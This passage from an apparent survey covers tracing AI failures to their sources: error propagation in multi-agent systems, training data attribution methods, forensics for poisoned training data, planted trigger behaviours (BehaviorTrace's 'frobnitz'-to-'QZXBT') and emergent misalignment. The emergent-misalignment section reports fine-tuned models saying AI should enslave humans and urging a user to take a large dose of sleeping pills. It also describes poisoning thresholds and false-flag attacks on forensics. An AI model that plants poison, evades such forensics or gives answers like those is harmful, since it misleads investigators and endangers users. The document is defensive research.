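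Agents also change what they pass on. Yu and colleagues ran each task with and without a planted error, under matched conditions, and measured how much the input and output of each call changed. In their model, one kind of error in the input, such as a false fact, can lead to another kind in the output, such as an irrelevant answer. The model's predictions of each set-up's susceptibility had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that exchanges between agents helped predict the receiver's errors even when the sender's answer was correct. Epidemic models have no counterpart to this, because in them only infected nodes can infect others.

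A failed run may also have more than one origin. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, it recorded a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure. The figure is rough because they did not measure the model's agreement with human annotators. But a method that must name a single source would miss at least one contributing fault in every such run.

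### Models and serving systems

Descent among models resembles the family tree of a virus. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) recovers a directed tree of parents and children from the changes that each stage of fine-tuning leaves, without help from the models' owners. But a tree is too simple if a developer trains one model on the outputs of several others. Two models may also share a trait because their developers used the same documents, without either model having passed it to the other.

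In a serving system, the main danger is an incomplete list of candidate sources. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs from one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent with an error. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators nevertheless blamed an agent for each failure, and in 21 cases they blamed one other than the coordinating agent. A plain text search found the crashes, so this finding does not depend on the AI annotations.

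The evidence is also scattered. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that the signs of an incident may lie with partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and that no single actor sees them all. They cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The first fault reported may therefore depend on who was looking, as the index case in an epidemic does. Zhan and colleagues note that security logs record selected events, not the whole history of an attack.

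### Training examples do not infect one another

Training examples fit the model of a spread through a network worst. This is an argument from how training works, not an experimental finding. An infected person makes other people infectious, but a training example does not change the next example. Each example slightly changes the same set of model weights, so there is no chain of examples to trace back and no affected region with a centre. Rumour centrality and the Jordan centre therefore do not apply.

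Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model writes its own training examples. If the training process rewards an odd phrase early on, the model will use it more often, which gives the process more chances to reward it. One example can then lead to another, but only through the weights, where its effect mixes with the effects of the rest of training.

The training procedure still serves as a forward model. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) frames the usual question as how the model would have behaved if the developer had trained it on a different subset of the data. The usual answer is a linear approximation, which gives each example a score and adds up the scores of the examples in the subset. Influence functions are one way to estimate these scores without retraining. The attribution question is about how much each example influenced the model's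 behaviour, whereas source detection assumes that exactly one candidate is the source.

### Five examples, none of them necessary

Suppose that five examples in a dataset each add 0.3 to a model's tendency to give dangerous advice, and that the model gives such advice only when the tendency is above 1.0. With all five, the tendency is 1.5, and the model gives dangerous advice. If the developer removes any one example and retrains, the tendency falls to 1.2 and the model still gives the advice. Removing any two lowers it to 0.9, and the model stops.

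The behaviour would have appeared without any one of the five examples, so by the but-for test none of them caused it, though together they plainly did. This is a form of overdetermination, where there are more causes than the effect needs.

Neither the first example the model saw nor the fourth is clearly the source. After the first, the tendency is only 0.3. The fourth takes it past the threshold, from 0.9 to 1.2, but only because three others came before it. If the developer had shuffled the data, a different example might have come fourth, and if the fourth had been missing, the fifth would have had the same effect.

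The question "Which example started it?" may therefore have no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the training run. When either of two infected people might have infected the other, a posterior of 50% for each describes our ignorance of a fact. But a posterior of 20% for each of the five examples would be a mistake, because it would mean that one of them was the source and the other four were not.

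Several measures replace the yes-or-no question with a degree, and they disagree about this case:

- Leave-one-out removes one example at a time and records whether the behaviour disappears. Every example scores 0.
- Shapley-style valuation, as *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) explains, treats training as a cooperative game and averages each example's contribution over many subsets. In a random order, an example switches the behaviour on only if it comes fourth, so each scores 1/5.
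- The degree of responsibility that Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use for agents depends on the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. Any two removals are enough here, so each example scores 1/2.

The Shapley scores add up to 1, so they can serve as shares. The degrees of responsibility add up to 2.5, and Du and Chen say that theirs are not shares of the outcome. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0, which would be misleading because the dataset accounted for the whole difference in the outcome.

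*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes the common philosophical remedy, which is to ask whether the effect depends on the candidate cause under some contingency, with certain other factors held fixed. Once one of the five examples is removed, the behaviour depends on each of the remaining four, so all five count as causes.

The same problem arises with agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out credit then collapses, because when one agent is removed, its clone can still do the same work.

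Real training can have thresholds too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 100 documents failed to plant a behaviour, while 250 reliably planted one in models of very different sizes. Removing any one of the 250 would probably not have made a visible difference.

An investigator can sometimes get round the problem by measuring the model's probability of giving a dangerous answer. Removing one example may change that probability even though the answers look the same. Another option is to test groups of examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes without it, and estimates this with a simpler stand-in model to avoid a great deal of retraining. The number of possible groups still grows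 quickly, from ten pairs among five examples to 499,500 among a thousand.

### Different data, same behaviour

Even when a whole dataset is at fault, the behaviour may not show which dataset it was. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. On questions outside those fields, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. An investigator who knew only that about 27% of a model's answers were misaligned could not tell whether it had been fine-tuned on the medical or the sports data. The models were also similar internally, as three of the five attention heads (components that carry information between words) most closely linked to the misbehaviour in each model were the same in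 all three.

A more detailed snapshot can help. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions for medical and financial advice scored 0.77 in one model family, while those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. They also found that questions closer to the training data, as measured inside the original model, tended to draw more harmful answers. So knowing which questions draw harmful answers may provide information about the source that the overall rate of harmful answers doesn't.

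*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) shows that a model's answers to neutral questions can reveal what data it was fine-tuned on. Rane fine-tuned a small model 36 times on 18 datasets and asked each version questions such as what its morning routine was. From the answers, a simple classifier identified the dataset 94% of the time. When the dataset was new to the classifier, it still picked the right subject area out of five 64% of the time, against 20% by chance. Using summary statistics of the weights instead of the answers reduced this to 42%, although Rane suspects that those statistics left out useful information.

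These results show that a model's behaviour can reveal something about its source. But Rane's classifier had a short list of candidate datasets, a single base model and a fixed training recipe, and each dataset made up the whole of the fine-tuning. A few hundred bad examples in a large mixture would probably be much harder to find. *idSCD* (2026), which identifies training datasets from a model's internals, warns that its results are statistical evidence, not definitive proof. In principle, even the weights may not be enough to identify the source, since different datasets can lead to almost the same weights, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes.

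### Running it again

AI developers have a great advantage over epidemiologists because they can rerun the process. Nobody can restart the AIDS epidemic without one traveller, but a developer can remove a batch of documents and retrain the model, or delete a message and let the agents continue from there. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares running a model again on the same input to having a time machine.

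This removes much of the danger of a wrong forward model, because the developer can use the system itself as the simulator. The developer can also plant a chosen source and see what follows.

Rerunning an agent system takes the fewest resources, but repeating a run exactly is difficult. Du and Chen require fixed model weights, fixed versions of all tools, recorded random seeds and a server that handles nothing else during the run, since processing several requests together changes how the computer rounds its sums. An investigator who uses a closed model over the internet cannot arrange these conditions, but can instead replay the incident many times, with and without the suspected cause, and compare how often the harm occurs.

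Retraining takes more computing power. Fine-tuning a small model may need only one ordinary graphics card, but repeating the pretraining of a leading model for each suspected group of documents would take far too much. It also wouldn't reproduce the original run exactly. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), small rounding errors can grow during training until precise replication is infeasible.

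The variation between runs can be large. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model three times, changing only the random seed. The planted behaviour appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If an investigator of the 100% run had removed some suspicious examples, retrained once and got 40%, the removal would have seemed to have a strong effect, even though another run on the full data also produced 40%. An investigator therefore needs several runs with the suspected examples and several without them. These runs show what the data tends to do rather than what happened in the original run.

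Lack of access also limits who can trace a failure. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) distinguishes developers, who have the model and the details of its training, from outsiders such as data providers, who depend on what the developer discloses. The people most likely to suffer from a failure, or to have reason to doubt the developer's account of it, usually cannot rerun anything.

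Logs have similar limits. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident, including the exact model version, the system prompt, the random seeds and the state of each tool. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing unless the law required it. These policies have good privacy reasons, but if someone notices a failure after two months, there may be nothing left to replay. Even Nautiyal, who designed the experiment, could not go back to the original training outputs for one analysis, because the logs held only short digital fingerprints of the text.

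### Origin, contributing cause and responsibility

Suppose an agent copies a wrong account number from a web page, another agent pays money into that account, and the company has recently switched off the check that would have caught the mistake. The error started on the web page, but both agents and the missing check contributed to the loss, and the company may be mainly responsible for it.

Investigators already encounter these differences. Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to judge where each failure began, then compared that origin with the step that human labellers considered decisive, meaning that correcting it would have avoided the failure. The two matched in only 40 of 88 runs. In 37, the origin came earlier, usually because a later step acted on a mistake already in a plan. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's proposed form for reporting AI incidents also separates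 a direct cause from a contributing factor.

Some contributing causes are harmless alone. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have done the damage in combination. A search for a single bad change could therefore have found none.

Du and Chen give a reason not to infer responsibility from causation. An insider could program an agent to issue a harmful command whenever it receives a message from a particular colleague's agent, and to behave well otherwise. Without that message there would have been no harm, so the colleague's agent counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though it is innocent. Their system therefore finds an agent culpable only if it broke a duty that someone had registered in advance and the breach changed the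 outcome.

They also count omissions as causes, such as a supervising agent's failure to send a required stop command. A search for the node where something began to spread would miss that agent, because it sent nothing.

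## Training experiments in which the cause was planted

The most direct way to test whether suspected examples caused a behaviour is to remove them and train the model again, which is known as leave-out retraining. But testing each example separately in a dataset of a million would take at least a million training runs. Training data attribution tries to estimate the results of those runs using only one run or a handful.

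### Estimating the effect of a removal

The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics. If a developer removes one of n training examples, the behaviour should change by about

(1/n) × gradient of the behaviour × inverse Hessian × gradient of the example's loss.

The behaviour has to be expressed as a number, such as the probability of a particular answer. Its gradient lists how fast that number would change as each of the model's weights increased. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and training lowers the average loss. Once training can lower the average no further, the gradients of the examples' losses cancel out. Removing an example upsets this balance, so the weights move until the remaining gradients cancel again. The Hessian measures the curvature of the average loss, and its inverse converts the imbalance into a movement of the weights,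 which is larger where the curvature is smaller.

The smallest useful example is a model with one weight, θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 to lower the average of ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, which is 4. At that point the gradients of the four losses are 3, 2, 1 and −6, and they add up to zero. If the behaviour of interest is θ itself, its gradient is 1, and the Hessian is also 1. For the removal of 10, the formula gives

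1/4 × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

The error arises because the formula treats the rate of change as constant. If the 10 counts with weight w, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). As w starts to decrease from 1, the mean falls at a rate of 1.5 per unit of weight, but this rate rises to 2.67 as w reaches 0. For a mean, removing k of n numbers always has n/(n − k) times the estimated effect. The error is negligible for one example in a million, but if the developer removes a fifth of the data, the true change is 25% larger than the estimate.

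Neural networks are much harder to analyze than a mean. Training usually stops before the gradients cancel, and the loss has many separate low points, so a retrained model may settle in a different one. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns, which makes it far too large to invert.

### Cheaper relatives

TracIn does not use the Hessian. For each of several versions of the model saved at different points in training, it multiplies a training example's gradient by the behaviour's gradient, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A large total means that a training step on this example would have had a strong effect on the behaviour.

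Leaving out the Hessian can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first as along the second. The behaviour's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (4, 0) and example B's is (0, 2). Comparing gradients directly gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 2. The influence function divides the first entry of each example's gradient by 10 and the second by 1, so A gets 0.4 and B gets 2.

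TRAK keeps a correction for curvature but first multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it into a much shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. TRAK then uses the compressed gradients to build a Hessian substitute that is small enough to invert. A third method, EK-FAC, approximates the Hessian one network layer at a time.

These shortcuts now run on very large models. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion weights using four graphics cards. A developer can therefore compute the scores for a large model, but they may still be wrong.

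### How well the estimates match retraining

The standard check is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and measure the behaviour. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the behaviour. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measurements. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

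By this measure, popular shortcuts such as TRAK and EK-FAC can do very badly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, leaving out a random 1% of the examples each time. TRAK and EK-FAC predicted the resulting losses no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, the correlation between their predictions and the actual results was about 0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom's own method scored 0.97 on the language model and 0.96 on the classifier. It calculates the influence function exactly, by working backwards through every step of the training run to find how a small change in the weight given to each example would have altered the result.

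This suggests that the idea behind influence functions is sound and that the errors come from the approximations. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, though, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data. They were predicting how one particular model would have turned out, while TRAK and EK-FAC predict an average over many possible runs. An investigation is usually concerned with one particular model, and a developer who has recorded the random seeds and the data order could in principle make this kind of prediction for it.

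The exact method takes three to five times as much computation as the original training for each behaviour it explains, which makes it impractical for the pretraining of a leading model. It also requires small changes to the training data to have smooth effects, and many standard training procedures need adjustment to meet this condition. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed when there are many predictions to explain. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of predictions as easily as a single prediction, so they measure a few well-chosen mixtures and estimate the rest. They tested this on the same kind of small image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights.

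The predictions also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, for the same reason that the formula underestimates the effect of removing 10 from the mean. Random removals are also an easy test. Removing any two of the five examples that jointly caused dangerous advice would have stopped it, but a random 1% of the data includes two or more of them only about once in a thousand draws. A method could therefore score very well on this test and still be wrong about those five examples.

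Retraining is itself a noisy measure. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared how much a model's output varies between runs on the same data with how much it varies between subsets of the training data. The first variance was 3.43 times the second for the image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 times the second for two small language models. If λ is this ratio and researchers average R runs per subset, the noise divides a method's correlation by √(1 + λ/R). On the image classifier, a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run result with a half to a fifth as many training runs.

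Even so, they say, retraining takes so much computation that such checks are limited to small models. *LoRIF* includes retraining checks on a model with 124 million weights. For the 70-billion-weight model, it reports the tail-patch score, which takes less computation. This method trains the finished model briefly on the top-ranked examples and checks whether the output becomes more likely. An increase shows that the examples can push the finished model towards the output, but not that the model would have behaved differently without them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared its tail-patch results with full retraining, but on only four test samples. So although there is good evidence that attribution is possible for large models, there is little direct evidence that its results are correct.

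### Poison Forensics

Researchers can avoid some of this expense by planting the cause. They insert bad examples, confirm that the behaviour appears, and then test whether a method picks out those examples.

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) planted the cause of failure in the training data of image classifiers and a malware detector. In one attack, they added a yellow square to 10% of the training images and gave those images a false label. The trained classifier then gave that label to other images with the square.

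Their system starts from one misclassified input and tries to clear groups of training examples of blame:

1. It calculates, for each training example, how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example. It then sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
2. It makes the model "unlearn" one cluster, by fine-tuning it to give every label the same probability on those examples while still getting the others right.
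3. If the model is at least as confident in the misclassification as before, the cluster was not needed for it, and the system discards the cluster as innocent.
4. It splits the remaining examples again and repeats the process until it can discard nothing more.

In the yellow-square attack, the average loss on the misclassified input was 0.09 before unlearning, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label. The loss fell to 0.02 (98%) after the model unlearned an innocent cluster, but rose to 6.91 (0.1%) after it unlearned the poisoned one.

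Precision is the share of blamed examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method finds. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was between 98.4% and 99.8% and recall between 96.8% and 99.9%. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in the yellow-square attack on a small image dataset. On a larger dataset, the computation had not finished after 15 days. Shan and colleagues attribute the low scores to poisoned examples working as a group, which makes each one's small contribution hard to measure.

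The poisoned examples that Shan and colleagues' system missed often contributed little to the attack. In an attack on face recognition that used eyeglasses as the trigger, the system found 97.1% of the poisoned examples. When the researchers removed the ones it had missed and repeated the attack, the success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned examples at random.

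Attempts to evade the system mostly weakened the attack. In one test, the attacker added 10,000 harmless decoys to make the clusters harder to separate. The system's precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

These figures are impressive, but they depend on favorable conditions. The investigator has the model, the training procedure and every training example, and at least half of the data is clean. The models are classifiers, whose errors are much easier to define than bad advice from a chatbot. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts an error that leads the system to trace the error to an innocent supplier of data. Even a correct list of poisoned examples reveals who supplied them only if the developer has kept reliable records of where each one came from.

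Later work has tried to identify the supplier directly. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where several organisations train a model together without showing one another their data. An earlier system for this setting made the model unlearn one contributor's data at a time and checked whether the error went away. *UTrace* shows that, in an idealised setting, even perfect unlearning fails if the attacker deliberately overdetermines the error by putting the same poison in two contributors' datasets, because either copy is enough to cause it. It also finds that the approximate unlearning in *Poison Forensics* differs from real removal in ways an attacker can exploit. *UTrace* instead ranks contributors by how closely the gradients of their most relevant examples match that of the misclassified input.

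*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar setting, in which participants train a shared model on their own devices. The method also works back from a misclassified input. The researchers proved that it can separate malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of a poisoning attack, and tested it on five datasets.

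### Planted facts

With language models, the cause may be a few words in a long document, a difficulty that these classifiers did not raise. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that stated them. For each fact, stated in N documents, they counted how many of those documents an attribution method ranked in its top N.

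TRAK found about 90% of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded ones per fact. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. A plain text search did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

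The documents' influence was detectable even though no single one of the 50 was necessary, so overdetermination does not explain why standard methods had trouble finding them here. The usual training loss scales a word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Once the model has learned the fact and predicts the key word with 99% confidence, this factor is only 0.01. Standard methods then average over the whole document, so the few words that state the fact hardly affect the score.

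Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and the distracting documents included, the share that the simplest gradient method found rose from 1% to 100%. Either change alone raised it to only about a third. On a separate benchmark that checks attributions by retraining, removing the factor improved the results of all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times.

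### BehaviorTrace

In the experiments so far, people wrote or altered the bad examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples, so a behaviour may arise because the training process rewarded the wrong ones. Nautiyal built BehaviorTrace, a set of tests released in October 2026, to find out whether attribution works in this setting. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion weights, and the planted behaviour was to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained another, "frobnitz".

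To plant the cause, Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on ten examples that linked the two words. Nautiyal then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four responses to each prompt and the training process made responses with above-average rewards more likely. During the first 200 of these steps, responses that contained QZXBT could earn a large bonus, but only a random half of the responses were eligible. The responses that received the bonus are the planted cause, and a good attribution method should rank them highest.

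Nautiyal first checked that the boosted responses strengthened the behaviour. In three training runs, leaving them out and retraining lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30. Leaving out the same number of other responses, chosen at random, did not change the share in any run, so the drop did not come simply from training on less data.

This check has some weaknesses. It used an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training. It also used only 20 test prompts, so the drops amount to seven, three and six prompts. In the first run, the model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of the prompts after the removal, because the ten fine-tuning examples had already taught it the link. An investigator looking for the first source would therefore have to name those examples, with the boosted responses as a contributing cause.

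#### Gradient size did as well as attribution

Nautiyal tested three gradient-based methods, including versions of TracIn and TRAK. All three compare a training gradient with the gradient of producing QZXBT. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the training steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour.

Precision here is the share of the m highest-ranked responses that were boosted, where m is the total number of boosted responses. Random ranking would give about 9%. The best targeted method reached 40.4%, 39.2% and 42.1% in the three runs. This was no clear improvement on ranking by gradient size alone, which reached 42.2%, 39.6% and 38.5%.

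In this kind of reinforcement learning, if all four responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the prompt has no effect on the weights. The bonus made the rewards differ, so steps with boosted responses tended to have larger gradients. All the methods had found the steps in which the model learned something. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with a non-zero gradient, the targeted methods had a precision of 44% to 48%, about the same as random ranking. They could hardly have done better, because each step had a single gradient, so all the responses in it received the same score.

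#### Fluency and unstable results

Nautiyal therefore calculated a separate gradient for each response. The original responses were no longer available, so this test used new ones written by a version of the model saved at step 100. The test compared responses to the same prompt and measured how often a method ranked one containing QZXBT above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

By step 100, the model wrote QZXBT in 82% to 93% of its responses, so it gave a low probability to responses without the word. Nautiyal calls this a fluency confound, because a method can pick out the responses with QZXBT by choosing those to which the model gives the highest probability. In the third run, ranking by average log-probability per token scored 0.724, gradient size scored 0.721, and the best targeted method scored 0.669. A method could therefore appear to trace the behaviour when it was only detecting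 typical responses.

Nautiyal then statistically corrected for fluency. The table shows what remained, with 95% confidence intervals. "Direction" means how well a response's gradient lines up with the gradient of producing QZXBT.

| Training run | Direction | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) |
| Second | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 0.52 (0.43–0.62) |
| Third | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) |

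The first run alone would lead to the conclusion that size works and direction is useless, and the second to the opposite conclusion, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Even within the second run, when the same saved model generated a new batch of responses, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. The confidence intervals reflect only the variation within one batch, so they don't show how much scores can change between batches. Nautiyal concludes that any attribution result for reinforcement learning from a single run is unreliable, including those in the paper itself.

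#### The signal that held

Nautiyal got one consistent result by comparing the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone, rather than of the whole response, with a target gradient built from places where the model had actually written the word. On the scale where 1 means the same direction, the two scored 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 in the three runs, each clearly above zero. When the target was built by artificially putting QZXBT at the start of a reply, the scores were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

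This agrees with what Yu and colleagues found for planted facts, where scoring the whole text diluted the evidence. The result also shows how easily an investigator can choose the wrong target, since both targets were gradients of producing the same word. In an earlier version of the code, Nautiyal had kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which included none of the entries for QZXBT. Any result from that version would have been meaningless, though the scores might not have shown it.

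The token-level signal is still only a lead, because Nautiyal showed that the relevant gradients align but did not use the signal to find the boosted responses. It may also depend on the behaviour being a single token. BehaviorTrace is the work of one independent researcher and covers three runs of one small model, with one training algorithm and one planted word. Its negative results are more useful than its positive ones, because one counterexample is enough to show that a method can score high precision without tracing the behaviour.

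### What a planted cause can show

When experimenters plant the cause of a behaviour in the training data, they know what a tracing method should find. If the method fails, they can rule out the explanation that the training data had nothing to do with the behaviour. Investigators of a real failure can rarely rule this out. Similarly, the source of most real outbreaks is never confirmed, so those outbreaks can't be used to check whether a method finds the right source.

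Success is harder to interpret, because a planted cause is usually easier to find than a natural one. Nautiyal chose to concentrate the bonus in an early part of training, and notes that other researchers found the causes of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) spread across a whole dataset. In several of the attacks that Shan and colleagues traced, a tenth of the data was poisoned and all of it served one purpose, so it formed a distinct cluster. A natural cause may be a slight tendency in many ordinary examples, in which case a clustering method would have no clear boundary to find between the examples that caused the failure and the rest.

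Planted causes also tend to contain distinctive text that is easy to search for. As Nautiyal acknowledges, a search for the string "QZXBT", combined with the reward records, would have found almost all the boosted responses without any gradients. The invented function names were just as easy to search for. An investigator who can search for such text hardly needs attribution, so these experiments provide little evidence of how much attribution would help where it is most needed, which is when the cause doesn't resemble the behaviour. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

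## Attributing broad misbehaviour to fine-tuning data

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, about 20% of its answers to neutral, open-ended questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) puts the rate in some newer models at up to about 50%.

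Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, researchers trained the model on the same requests with secure code, and no misalignment appeared. In the other, the assistant's insecure code stayed the same, but the users asked for it for educational purposes, and the model again showed no misalignment in the tests. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment, and it mattered that the users had not asked for security holes. The amount of data mattered too, since training on 500 different examples had little effect.

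These controls are good evidence that the dataset caused the behaviour, because each changed only one thing. They don't show which of the 6,000 examples were responsible, or whether the behaviour can be traced to particular examples.

### Harmful answers that do not resemble the data

A plain text search did well in the planted-fact experiments, but searching 6,000 insecure programs for "sleeping pills" would probably find nothing. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that people describe the training task with one concept, such as writing insecure code, and the resulting behaviour with a quite different one, such as being generally evil.

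Attribution methods that use gradients often favour training examples that share incidental details with the answer, although they should do better than methods that compare words, because they compare effects on the model's weights. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions was asked about revenge and recommended a black-market weapon. Its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Standard influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

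### Searching by concept

Concept Influence, a method Kowal and colleagues published in February 2026, replaces the single answer with a direction in the model's internal activity. Researchers have found directions that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, and the further a model's activity points that way, the more it tends to show the trait. The method uses the influence-function formula but measures how each training example affects activity in the chosen direction. An investigator can then look for the examples that pushed the model towards "evil", rather than those that made a particular sentence more likely.

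They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken maths solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked all the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked, retrained the models, and had another AI model score the answers for the trait from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions throughout. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. Qwen's evil score was only about 1 after training on the full insecure code dataset, and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

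A much faster method measures how strongly each example's own text activates the direction, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It worked well when the training data was close in subject to the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, presumably because nothing in the text of a wrong sum looks evil.

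The low-compute method did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations, of which 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the method rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

Concept Influence ranks individual examples, and the retraining tests support its rankings. But half of each synthetic dataset was harmless, so a method could do well on those tests just by telling the bad examples from the harmless ones.

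### Some bad examples matter more than others

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, September 2026) removed this shortcut by using datasets in which every example was bad. The datasets contained wrong advice about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples for each subject. Most of the experiments used OLMo 3 7B, a model whose training data is public.

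To define the behaviour, they collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model grade the answers. They then built a gradient that pointed towards the worse answers to each question and away from the better ones, which cancels out what the answers share, such as being written in English. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, the influence-function shortcut described in the last section. Ranking them with a simpler comparison of gradients gave similar results.

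They retrained the model 12 times for each filter they tested, with different random starting points and data orders. This makes their results much more reliable than those from single runs, which proved very unreliable in BehaviorTrace. The table gives the results for career advice.

| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
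| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the 20% that the classifier WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores contain information that a judgement of the text alone misses.

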